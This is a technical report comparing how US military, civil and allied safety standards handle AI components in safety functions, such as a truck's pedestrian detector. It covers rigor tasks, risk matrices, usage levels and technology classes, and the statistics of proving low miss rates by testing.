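Nagy and Sivapragasam wrote their paper with Loren Edwards, a fellow Navy engineer, with funding from the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity. They found that the standard's method of deciding which functions matter for safety works for AI without changes, because severity and control don't depend on how the software was built. The problems arise in the work that follows, especially the code analysis at index 1.

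For ordinary software, that analysis includes a technique called modified condition/decision coverage. For the rule "brake if the truck is moving and an object is within ten meters", a tester has to show that changing either condition alone can change the result. This exposes a condition that the programmer forgot to connect. A neural network performs much the same arithmetic on every image, and what it has learned is stored in its numerical weights. A handful of images might therefore run every line of its code without revealing whether it can recognize a person lying down. Testing every possible input is impractical, since there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels.

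Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that full rigor is probably impossible for an AI function at index 1. If so, the program must record the risk as High every time. A more lenient team could review only the short, conventional code that runs the network and declare the code analysis complete. That would follow the wording of the requirement but reveal almost nothing about which people the detector misses. MIL-STD-882E doesn't settle which interpretation is right.

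The paper proposes giving the AI less control. When a function could contribute to a death, moving it from category 1 or 2 to category 3 changes the index from 1 to 2 and removes the need for the code analysis. To make this move, the program has to add redundant, independent safeguards. Whether a second neural network could be one of them is a separate question.

Following this advice makes the truck safer, because a rangefinder and a bumper switch can catch some of the detector's misses. But it does little to increase the credit for the detector itself, since those devices should get the credit for what they catch. Index 2 also still requires analysis of the architecture and design. The paper lists among its open questions what such analysis would mean when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works.

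### Deciding what counts as AI, and whether to use it

Nagy and Sivapragasam propose a test to decide which functions need special treatment. A function gets one point if developers built it from approximate data, such as simulations or synthetic images, instead of an equation that accurately describes the physics. It gets another if they built it from a sample of the cases it might encounter instead of all of them. A function that scores 1 or 2 is what they call an "AI Type."

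The truck's detector scores at least 1, because nobody can photograph every person in every position and kind of weather. If some of the training images are synthetic, it scores 2. The F-16's ground-avoidance system would probably score 0, because it relies on a terrain map and the laws of motion. One advantage of the test is that a contractor can't avoid it by calling a learned model "advanced analytics". But it is broad enough to include a simple line fitted to a sample of measurements, a method engineers have used for far longer than neural networks.

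Developers then have to justify using AI for any function that scores a point. The safety team asks whether conventional code could do the job using approximations, or whether developers could split the cases into smaller groups and write ordinary rules for each. If developers plan to use a deep network, the team asks whether they have enough training data and have considered simpler methods. Conventional code is the preferred choice wherever it meets the need. For the truck, splitting the cases might mean using a rangefinder inside the depot, where anything in the lane is a reason to stop, and keeping the learned detector for roads lined with bushes.

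Developers must next justify the function's autonomy. They must document whether a person or conventional technology could check the AI's output. If neither could, they must describe the AI's weaknesses, including its expected success rate and how well its training data represents real use, and say whether outsiders will review the data and results.

The team tried these ideas on an invented system of two robots that deliver hazardous packages. Handing a package to the wrong person is a Catastrophic mishap. The robots travel by GPS, then switch to a network that recognizes the recipient's profile. The developers planned to train this network largely on synthetic images. The exercise raised useful questions, such as whether the training data should include corrupted messages between subsystems. But the team had finished only the design analysis and was still building the system, so the paper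 can't show that following its advice prevents mishaps.

*Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, the slides for the same work (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021), compares an AI system to a person, who needs the right training and can be expected to succeed only with some likelihood. If the same is true of an AI system, a safety analysis has to state how likely it is to succeed, which fits badly with a standard that avoids likelihoods for software.

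### Fourteen tasks in five stages

Bruce Nagy later developed rigor tasks specifically for AI. According to Green's summary, there are fourteen tasks across five stages: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. Each task is a set of questions that help developers judge a function's safety and reliability. Which tasks a program performs depends on how much confidence it needs.

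In *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, Nagy (2022) applies between four and nine of the tasks at each stage. Those counts add up to 32, so a typical task applies at more than one stage. This makes sense for training data, which affects what developers can require of the model, how they design it and what a test result means. Nagy also puts the first nine tasks in an Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which a program office can require from a contractor.

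These tasks fill part of the gap at index 1 because they cover the data and training that shape a model's behavior. But they don't produce a failure rate, so a team could answer all the questions well and still not know whether its detector misses one person in 50 or one in 5,000.

### A worked example

Suppose a person enters a truck's path once every 100 hours and, without a detector, the truck would strike that person one time in 10. Over a million hours, people would enter the path 10,000 times and the truck would strike them 1,000 times.

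In an example with invented numbers, the program installs a detector that misses 1 percent of people in the conditions engineers tested, which cover 95 percent of encounters. In the other 5 percent, which happen in untested conditions, perhaps in smoke or on snow, it misses 30 percent.

| Conditions | People entering the path | Miss rate | People missed | People struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 9,500 | 1% | 95 | 9.5 |
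| Elsewhere | 500 | 30% | 150 | 15 |
| All | 10,000 | 2.45% | 245 | 24.5 |

The detector is still well worth having, since it cuts the number of people struck from 1,000 to about 25. But a program that relied on its test report would have expected 10 and claimed a hundredfold reduction in risk, when the actual reduction was about 41-fold. The untested 5 percent of encounters account for 61 percent of the misses.

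More work on the tested conditions would help less than work on the others. If the engineers eliminated every miss in the tested conditions, the truck would still strike 15 people. If they instead reduced the miss rate in the other conditions to 1 percent, it would strike 10.

A real program wouldn't know the 30 percent figure, because nobody has tested the detector in those conditions. It could assume the worst, that the detector misses everyone there. The truck would then strike 59.5 people, a roughly 17-fold reduction. The program could defend that reduction without knowing how the detector performs in smoke or snow, but it would need a sound estimate of how often the truck will meet such conditions. If the truck met them 20 percent of the time instead of 5, the defensible reduction would fall to about 5-fold.

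False stops reduce the benefit further. If the detector makes *f* false stops per hour and each has a chance *h* of causing an equally serious accident, the accident rate per hour with the detector is

0.01 × 0.0245 × 0.1 + f × h = 0.0000245 + f × h

Without the detector, the accident rate is 0.001 per hour, so the detector's benefit disappears when false stops cause 0.0009755 accidents per hour (f × h). If one false stop in 1,000 causes an accident, that happens at about one false stop per hour. If one in 100 does, as might happen in a tightly spaced convoy, the threshold is about one false stop every ten hours.

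Staying below one false stop per hour is harder than it may sound. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if any single false detection triggers a stop, the detector must wrongly report a person in fewer than one image in 36,000 to do more good than harm.

Much of the benefit disappears well before that point. If false stops happen once every ten hours and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident, they would cause 100 accidents in a million hours, on top of the 24.5 from misses. The detector would then reduce accidents by a factor of 8 instead of 41, and false stops would cause four out of five of the remaining accidents.

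These differences barely affect the truck's rating in the risk matrix. If every accident could kill and the program measures probability per hour, the truck without a detector has an Occasional probability and a High risk. With the detector, the probability is Remote and the risk is Serious, whether the truck has 25, 125 or 999 accidents in a million hours.

MIL-STD-882E allows teams to use numbers like these. It generally prefers quantitative data when they are "appropriate and representative", and it says only that software assessments can't rely *solely* on severity and probability. A miss rate from the tested conditions is representative of 95 percent of this truck's encounters, so the safety case has to cover the remaining 5 percent another way.

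### Hardware and software on different scales

The main objection to grading software by rigor is that it leaves no common measure for hardware and software risk. Suppose the truck's brake fails once in 100,000 stops, while the detector is graded "index 1, all tasks complete". An engineer deciding which to improve can't tell from these two facts which is more likely to kill someone, and can't combine them into a risk for the whole truck.

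An appendix to the standard partly addresses this, though only as guidance. It rates a software defect by how many independent interlocks or human actions would still stand between the defect and a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. The risk is High with none left, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. If a truck has only the detector, a defect that makes the detector miss people would be a High risk. Adding a laser rangefinder that can stop the truck would lower the risk to Serious.

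The method is easy to apply, but it doesn't fit the rest of the standard well. The main risk matrix has no Low cell for a hazard that could kill someone, while this table allows a Low rating for a defect that could contribute to such a hazard. The method also counts a human action as equal to an interlock, although the standard's order of precedence ranks devices above warnings and procedures. It doesn't account for how reliable each remaining safeguard is. It is also written for defects, so a team would first have to agree that a model's failure to detect a person is a defect, even though the model never had an exact specification.

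The two scales can be awkward in practice. At the Arnold complex, who may accept a Serious risk depends on whether the rating came from the hazard matrix or the software matrix. According to the Department of the Air Force, a hazard that MIL-STD-882E rates Serious counts as Medium there, and a group or division commander may accept it. In the complex's software matrix, Serious counts as High, so the decision goes to the commander of the whole complex.

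But an invented failure rate would be worse than none. If a contractor gave the software a failure rate of "one in a million", the figure would look as reliable as the measured one for the brake, and the program might remove a real safeguard because of it. An outsider can at least inspect the work that rigor requires, for example by checking whether the code review took place and reading what it found.

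I expect most engineers would find this convincing for conventional software, because a logic error has no effect until certain inputs trigger it, and then the software fails every time it receives them.

The case is less clear for a learned detector. Engineers can measure how often it misses people by running it on thousands of labeled images, which weakens the claim that nobody can estimate its failure rate. The usual substitute for a failure rate is also less useful here, because reading the detector's code reveals so little about its behavior. A sensible analysis would probably use the measured miss rate for the tested conditions, a pessimistic assumption for other conditions, and rigor tasks to check that the data and the test were sound.

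### The Army's adapted assessment

The safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command (AMCOM) assesses whether equipment is safe enough to release to soldiers. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* reports that the office has begun updating its software safety regulation, AMCOM Regulation 385-17, to cover AI. The processes under review include how the office determines the level of rigor, grades the software's control and works out the software's contribution to system risk.

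The briefing sorts AI systems into three levels, each divided in two. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems work in a team with one, and level 3 systems make decisions or take actions themselves. A person can override a system at level 3A but not at 3B, and the office expects to handle requests up to 3A. These levels resemble the software control categories but do not match them. For example, an automatic brake with an override switch would be level 3A. But if a false stop causes a crash within a second, a person has no time to use the switch, so the brake may still belong in software control category 1.

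Mutuel also wants to combine two assessments that the Army has kept separate: those of the risk from the equipment and the risk from how soldiers use it. In the worked example, the most important number was the share of encounters in untested conditions. The truck's designers don't control that share, because it changes when a commander sends the truck into snow. Under the combined approach, the units that receive an AI system would monitor it and report back so the safety office could revise the figure.

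To find hazards, the office uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, model who or what controls each process, identify commands that would be unsafe in a given situation, and then work out how each could come about. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and all four apply to the truck's brake:

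- The truck does not brake for a person.
- It brakes when braking is dangerous, as in an ambush.
- It brakes too late.
- It releases the brake too soon, while someone is still under the truck.

This list includes both false stops and missed people from the start, so an analyst is less likely to leave out the *f × h* term, but it doesn't supply the numbers. The office applied STPA to a planned family of Army aircraft and reports that the analysis revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases. Mutuel calls such methods an avenue but not a complete solution.

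### A revision still in progress

According to Green, the Air Force Materiel Command's January 2021 draft revision, MIL-STD-882F, brought AI into the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors. Its AI criticality matrix, AI criticality index, and level of rigor for AI were unfinished, so a program could not use the draft to determine how much work an AI safeguard needs.

The next month, defense standardization officials decided to set up a joint working group, which first had to consider whether a civil standard could replace the military one. Federal law requires agencies to use civil standards where practical. Hales reports that the group identified 31 candidates and found only GEIA-STD-0010 worth a full evaluation. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because the standard had no mandatory risk matrix and its wording wasn't contractually binding.

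Change 1, the September 2023 amendment on civilian harm, directed programs to identify requirements for reducing such harm. The plan behind it gave examples such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. The amendment didn't add an index or rigor tasks for AI.

The group started compiling its list of 62 gaps in May 2023 and expected to need two or three months. DeLuca and Vega reported the total in October 2024 but don't say how many of the gaps concern AI. If officials keep the standard, the Air Force will publish the revision in stages, first 882F and then 882G, so AI guidance could appear in either edition.

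There is no sign that MIL-STD-882F had been published by October 2026. The Arnold complex's supplement still relies on MIL-STD-882E, and the Department of Defense's undated web page *System Safety Engineering* lists the working group as still updating that standard.

Programs could add Nagy's tasks for any function that counts as an AI Type without waiting for the new edition. MIL-STD-882E lets them use their own software matrices with formal approval, and its guidance says these should require at least as much rigor as the originals. The Arnold complex has already tailored its software matrix, but none of the differences it lists concerns AI.

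## How civil and allied safety standards treat AI in a safety function

Engineers outside the US military also have to decide whether a learned component may perform a safety function. A safety function, such as the truck's automatic stop, brings a machine to a safe state or keeps it there when a particular danger arises. The main civil standard advises against using AI in all but the least demanding of these functions. Under a newer international report, the answer depends on what the AI does and how well engineers can assess it. Engineers can also add the AI as an extra and claim no safety credit for it. The UK Ministry of Defence asks for evidence in proportion to how much people will rely on the system.

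### The "not recommended" entry in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronic safety systems in general, and several industries have based their own standards on it. A hazard analysis assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which limits how often the function may fail. The limit takes one of two forms, depending on how often the function has to act.

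| SIL | Acts once a year or less: chance of failing when needed | Acts more often: dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 to 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

The detector in the earlier example misses 245 people in a million hours of driving. If every miss counts as a dangerous failure, that is about 25 times the SIL 1 limit. If only the 24.5 resulting collisions count, the rate is still above the limit. Yet with the same 2.45 percent miss rate, the detector would fall within SIL 1 if people stepped in front of the truck no more than once a year.

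Engineers compare these limits mainly with the failure rates of hardware, which breaks at random. For software, IEC 61508 prescribes more demanding development methods at higher levels, much as MIL-STD-882E does. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a Norwegian university textbook chapter by Lundteigen, explains the grades that the standard gives to each method. Developers who leave out a "highly recommended" method must explain why. They should avoid a "not recommended" method, and justify it if they use it anyway.

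The current edition, from 2010, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among the methods for designing software. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability and Safety of Critical Infrastructure* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) reports that this method is "not recommended" from SIL 2 upward. At SIL 1 the standard has no recommendation for or against it, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices.

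Read literally, the entry covers only AI used for fault correction, which means working out what has gone wrong in a running system and putting it right. A pedestrian detector doesn't do that. Analog Devices also quotes a passage from another part of the standard suggesting that AI could support "supervisory actions" in "diverse channels of a system", meaning channels that engineers have built in different ways. Even so, most readers apply the entry to AI in general. Sovrano and Masetti conclude that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical systems. Lundteigen writes that it does not permit AI at all, although Lundteigen's own definition of "not recommended" allows a developer to use AI with a good enough justification.

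Such a justification would be hard to write, because the standard's objections apply to almost any neural network. The standard lists properties that are difficult to achieve with AI, including correctness against a specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behavior, and a design that engineers can verify and test. Sovrano and Masetti connect simplicity to the further danger that people may feel safe only because they lack the information that would worry them.

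A good service record could be another way to justify a device. Lundteigen describes a route that lets manufacturers base hardware requirements on field experience, and cites the certification company Exida's suggestion of 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. A thousand devices running continuously would take 3.4 years to accumulate those hours. But an upgrade can invalidate the old data, a particular problem for a detector that engineers retrain each time they find people it misses.

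Sovrano and Masetti find similar restrictions in standards for railways, process plants and machinery. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, doesn't mention AI, and they interpret this as permission to use it. Analog Devices argues instead that the advice in IEC 61508 should still apply where ISO 26262 doesn't cover AI. A truck supplier could therefore get opposite answers from two competent assessors. MIL-STD-882E has no guidance on AI either, so it is open to the same disagreement.

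The railway industry recently reconsidered its restriction and kept it. A draft amendment to the European railway software standard, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), adds guidance on AI but leaves the technical requirements and recommendations unchanged. It describes four challenges that nobody can yet be confident of solving, even with techniques now in development: collecting complete enough training data, verifying software whose structure nobody can analyze, checking that the software has learned the right function, and dealing with adversarial attacks and the software's reliance on correlations instead of causes.

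The draft allows some machine learning. Developers would still write the ordinary code around a model to the existing requirements, and they would add new methods for the training process and the trained model.

### A new edition of IEC 61508

The IEC circulated a draft of the software part of IEC 61508's third edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), for a vote that closed in May 2025. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the finished edition in early 2027, according to its undated web page *Standards Development*. Sovrano and Masetti had expected the European Union's AI Act to force the standard's revision or replacement by 2024, which was too early.

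The draft's scope explicitly includes some AI. According to the text that the British standards body BSI has posted, the new edition will apply to software in "technology class I", and to software in class II in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. These classes come from a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. A learned detector in class II would have a route to compliance under the new edition, which the 2010 edition doesn't offer, but a detector in class III would not.

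### Grading AI by role and by what engineers can assess

TR 5469 is guidance, so nobody has to comply with it. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). TR 5469 gives an AI component two grades. One is the usage level, which depends on the component's role, as this table shows. The truck examples in the table are interpretations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the supply truck |
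|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | The detector triggers the brake |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but can't make its decisions automatically | A network checks the brake sensors for faults and reports them to a mechanic |
| B1 | Helps only in development, but the resulting function can decide automatically | A network calculates a table of braking distances, which ordinary code then uses |
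| B2 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function can't decide automatically | A network helps engineers choose the layout of an operator's display |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network slows the truck near crowds, so the rangefinder has to stop it less often |
| D | Is outside the safety function and can't affect it | A network counts pallets on a separate computer |

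A component's technology class depends on how far engineers can show that it has the properties that safety requires. Engineers can develop and review a Class I component using existing safety standards. For a Class II component, those standards cover only some of the work, but engineers can identify extra methods for the rest. For a Class III component, engineers can't satisfy the required properties even with extra methods.

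A single detector can contain parts in different classes. The code that performs a network's arithmetic may be Class I, because engineers can review it like any other code. The trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. The classification therefore separates two parts that a lenient team might confuse under MIL-STD-882E.

The detector is at level A1 when it serves as an automatic stop. If it is Class II, the developers have to assemble suitable requirements from existing standards and the report's advice on testing, monitoring and architecture. If it is Class III, then according to the report no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. Giving a Class III detector a less critical role doesn't help much, because the same conclusion applies at every level from A1 down to C. The class stops mattering only at level D, where the detector can't affect the safety function.

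The grading depends heavily on the line between Class II and Class III, which two teams could easily draw in different places. One team might decide that a large test program and a backup sensor make up for what the existing standards can't cover, while another might decide that no test shows what the detector will do in smoke. The report's table is only an example of a classification, and it doesn't give a miss rate or a number of test images that would separate the two classes.

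TS 22440 is supposed to supply firmer requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes a first part with requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safeguards around AI, and for AI that helps engineers design or verify a safety function. ISO and IEC registered that part as a project in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. A third part, with worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's schedule. The treatment of Class II in the new IEC 61508 therefore depends on a document that was still partly in draft this spring.

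### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that TR 5469 takes too narrow a view of how AI fits into a machine. TR 5469 describes AI as a model, which holds what the system has learned, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. It treats the algorithm much like an ordinary software library, so existing methods can often handle it. The truck's detector fits this description because its weights are the model, and ordinary code uses them to produce "person" or "no person".

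Ladkin's counterexample is an adaptive flight controller that NASA tested on a modified F-15 in the early 2000s. A neural network in the controller helped adjust the commands to the aircraft's control surfaces and engines, so that a pilot could still fly normally after the aircraft lost some of those surfaces. Because the aircraft would respond to a wrong command from the network, Ladkin argues that any safeguard has to sit between the controller and the parts it moves. He concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers.

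This is a serious problem for a truck in which one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking. It matters less for the report's grading scheme, because the usage levels and classes don't depend on the split between model and algorithm. An engineer could still place NASA's controller at level A1 and ask which class it belongs to. If the network keeps learning in flight, the scheme excludes it anyway, since every level except D allows learning only during development. Ladkin also acknowledges that the report gives prediction as just one example of an output, so the mismatch with control commands is less decisive.

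Ladkin also complains that the report leaves "model" and "algorithm" undefined. The published text does define an "AI model", but not an algorithm. Its definition covers any physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system or process, which would include a paper map. Ladkin's suggestion is more useful for a safety team. He recommends establishing what the rest of the system will use the model to determine, and whether anyone can make a case that the model does so accurately. For the truck, the model would have to determine whether a person is in this lane, at this distance and in this light.

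### Fitting AI without claiming credit

Level C includes AI that clearly reduces risk but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. A program could use this level to install the detector without first proving how often it works, if it showed that a speed limit, a rangefinder and a bumper switch make the truck safe enough without the detector. Aviation treats airliners' collision-avoidance systems similarly, since air traffic controllers must keep aircraft safely apart without relying on them.

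The advantage is that a program can't use an underestimated miss rate to justify removing another safeguard. If the detector misses everyone in snow, the truck is still as safe as the program claimed. People may also get the protection years sooner, because the program doesn't have to wait for a way to prove how well the detector works.

But a program can't treat the detector's harm as zero as well, so its false stops still need a full hazard analysis.

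The approach also works only as long as people behave as though the detector weren't there. Suppose a slow speed limit and a rangefinder limit a fleet of trucks to 20 collisions with people in a million hours, and an official accepts that risk. The program then adds a detector that prevents nine in ten of those collisions, leaving two. Commanders notice the good record and raise the speed limit. The faster trucks would hit 100 people in a million hours without the detector, and they hit 10 with it.

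The trucks still collide half as often as the official accepted, so nothing prompts a new review. But whenever the detector stops working, the credited safeguards alone will allow five times the accepted rate of collisions. The detector therefore no longer belongs in level C, because its failure would make the risk unacceptable. The program could notice this change by recording each time the detector stopped a truck and the rangefinder did not. A rising count would show that the fleet had come to depend on the detector, which nobody had verified.

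### Evidence in proportion to reliance

The UK Ministry of Defence directive *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires confidence in a system to be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it." It doesn't set a level above which it discourages AI. Risk owners must judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence supports that confidence. Where conditions change too quickly for good evidence, they must understand the uncertainty and explain the resulting risk to everyone involved in operating the system.

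Because AI can be unpredictable and opaque, the directive also requires programs to weigh the risks of using it against those of existing conventional technology. For any AI component with a risk assessed as major or above, programs should record their reasons for using AI and get them approved. For the truck, this would mean comparing the detector with a laser rangefinder. The rangefinder is easier to verify, but it may stop the truck for so many bushes that soldiers switch it off.

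When the ministry buys a civilian robot or vehicle that contains AI, the program must identify how military use differs from the conditions the product was designed for, then test whether those differences make the AI perform worse. For example, a detector from a warehouse vehicle may never have processed an image of a person in camouflage, and people in the warehouse were not trying to deceive it.

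Under the directive, programs may tailor requirements that an AI application can't meet, but they must assess and manage the extra risk. This flexibility is useful in a field that changes quickly, but the outcome depends on the judgment of whoever owns the risk. The directive has no scale of dependability, by design, so a program can't determine from the word "commensurate" whether a detector needs 1,000 test encounters or a million.

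*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a more detailed British guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology that the ministry sponsored, doesn't supply that number either. It finds a gap between the methods that developers use for AI and those that conventional safety standards recommend, and proposes filling it with other safety arguments, built on ten topics that include data, security, human factors and maintenance. It also cautions that engineers have no agreed norms for good practice and that following the guide may not be enough to comply with the law.

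Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, has commissioned similar advice from the consultancy Adelard. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (March 2026), which is not the regulator's policy, recommends examining the whole system, including the people who supervise the AI and any monitors that limit what it can do, before analyzing the hazards of the AI component. The aim is to find uses in which the rest of the plant can tolerate the AI's uncertain reliability. Adelard mostly assumes that a model stops learning before installation. To approve a model that kept learning, engineers would have to show that every possible change in its behavior was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

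For the truck, the same reasoning would start with how much harm could result if the detector missed a person. In a depot where trucks move at walking pace and have bumper switches, a miss may cause a bruise, so modest evidence could be enough. On a fast road, where nothing else can stop the truck in time, the same detector would need far more evidence.

### Four verdicts on one detector

Suppose a hazard analysis requires the truck's automatic stop to meet SIL 2. The detector might be the only safeguard that can meet this requirement, or other safeguards might already meet it.

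| Approach | The detector is the only automatic stop | Other safeguards already meet the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Not recommended, so the developers would need an exceptional justification | Acceptable if the detector can't interfere with the other safeguards |
| TR 5469 | Possible for Class II, but no known route for Class III | The same, because level C still depends on the class |
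| No credit | Unacceptable, because the truck would have no safeguard that counts | Acceptable if false stops don't add too much risk |
| JSP 936 | Acceptable if the evidence justifies relying on it completely | Acceptable with less evidence, as long as people don't come to rely on it |

The approaches disagree most about using a detector as the only automatic stop when it has an excellent test record but nobody can explain how it works. It could pass under JSP 936 if the risk owner found the tests convincing and the conventional alternatives were worse. An assessor using the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 would probably reject it, because good test results don't make the neural network simpler or easier to review. Under TR 5469, the answer would depend on whether the assessor accepted those tests as one of the extra methods that Class II allows.

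The two approaches also differ on adding a mediocre detector to a truck that is already safe enough without it. The no-credit approach would allow a detector that catches only half of the people who step into the road, provided that it rarely stops the truck by mistake. TR 5469 would still have no route for it if the network were Class III, because the detector can brake the truck and so can't qualify for level D.

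## Showing by test that an AI mitigation works

The British directive does not specify how many test encounters a detector should pass. A program can calculate the number once it decides what miss rate to claim and how confident it needs to be.

### Counting encounters without a miss

Suppose the detector misses a share *p* of the people who step in front of the truck. It detects any one person with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* people in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 has a 90 percent chance of detecting 100 people in a row, so detecting 100 in a row is weak evidence that a detector misses fewer than that. Its chance of detecting 2,995 in a row is 5 percent. If a detector does detect 2,995 in a row, engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than one person in 1,000.

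For any confidence *C*, they set the chance of a lucky pass equal to 1 − *C* and solve for *n*:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, a mitigation must handle about 3/*p* encounters without a miss, so showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many encounters. Raising the confidence to 99 percent takes only about 1.5 times as many. For a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the number rises from 2,995 to 4,603.

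The 95 percent confidence level means that a detector that misses at least one person in 1,000 would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The chance that a detector is good enough once it has passed may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how likely the detector was to be good before the test.

| Claim: the detector misses fewer than | Encounters needed with no misses | Encounters needed with one miss |
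|---|---|---|
| 1 person in 50 | 149 | 236 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 149,786 | 237,192 |

In the earlier example, the first claim in the table would lower the truck's risk to Serious, and the last would lower it to Medium. If a team can stage an encounter every five minutes, it can run 149 of them in under two working days and 2,995 in about six weeks, but 149,786 would take about six years. Without staging, a truck that meets a person once every 100 hours would need 299,500 hours of driving to reach 2,995 encounters, or 34 years without stopping.

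False stops need a separate test, measured in hours of ordinary driving. To show with 95 percent confidence that they happen less than once every ten hours, the truck has to drive for about 30 hours without one. That is easy by comparison, but the driving has to include the drifting smoke and roadside bushes that cause false stops.

### One miss

If the detector misses one person during the 2,995 encounters, confidence in the one-in-1,000 claim drops from 95 to 80 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the team can now claim only that the detector misses fewer than about one person in 630. It would need 1,747 more encounters without a second miss to make the original claim.

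The team should decide before the test whether to allow that extension. If it adds encounters after each miss until the detector passes, a bad detector gets several tries, and the true probability of accepting it rises above 5 percent.

A good detector can also fail the test. One that misses only one person in 2,000 misses people half as often as the claim allows, but it has a 78 percent chance of missing somebody during the test and so failing. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, it would have to miss no more than about one person in 58,000. A contractor therefore has good reason to ask for a longer test that allows a few misses.

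### Where the formula breaks down

The calculation assumes that encounters are independent, that they resemble those the truck will meet in use, and that the detector doesn't change.

Video makes it easy to overcount independent encounters. A camera that takes ten images a second records 100 images of someone who spends ten seconds crossing the road, so 30 such crossings produce 3,000 images. But the images of each crossing show the same person in the same jacket and light, so the team has run 30 trials, far fewer than the roughly 3,000 needed to support the one-in-1,000 claim. Thirty trials without a miss show only that the miss rate is likely below about one in ten.

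Multiplying error rates across images is misleading because the errors can share a cause. A jacket that matches the background, for example, may make the detector miss a person in five images in a row. If the detector misses a person in 5 percent of images, treating those misses as independent would give a probability of 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. Separate crossings can also be related, as when the same ten soldiers walk the same course all afternoon.

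Staged encounters differ from real ones because testers should not send thousands of soldiers into the path of a moving truck. They can use dummies on rails, but dummies don't stumble, crouch or suddenly change direction as people do. In war there may also be smoke, mud on the camera lens and people running for cover, some of whom may be trying to avoid detection.

A test can include the right conditions but in the wrong proportions. Suppose a team expects 5 percent of encounters to happen in smoke or snow, so it runs about 150 of its 2,995 test encounters in those conditions. That is enough to support a miss rate of about one in 50 in smoke or snow. If the truck goes to war and half of its encounters happen in those conditions, the same clean test supports an overall miss rate of only about one in 100, even though the detector has not changed. The National Academies describe the same problem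 in medicine, where an imaging system trained at a university hospital is then used on a different mix of patients, such as veterans or people from rural areas.

The detector itself may change between the test and the field. Engineers may replace the camera, retrain the model, or compress the network to fit the truck's computer. The test results apply only to the version tested.

### Rates too low to test

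Some safety requirements are too strict to verify by testing, even if all three assumptions held. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. To observe one failure, a tester would have to run one copy for about 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

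They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For six programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

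This projection is even less reliable for a learned detector, because repairing the detector by retraining it on people it missed may cause it to miss others it previously detected.

The other workaround is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and have the versions vote on the output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as long a test as showing that a single program is ultra-reliable. Butler and Finelli give a hypothetical in which testers run the voting system for 100 years without a joint failure, conclude that the versions are independent, and overestimate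 the system's reliability several hundredfold.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 about software that needs ultra-high dependability. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing to validate software at SIL 4, its strictest level, but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

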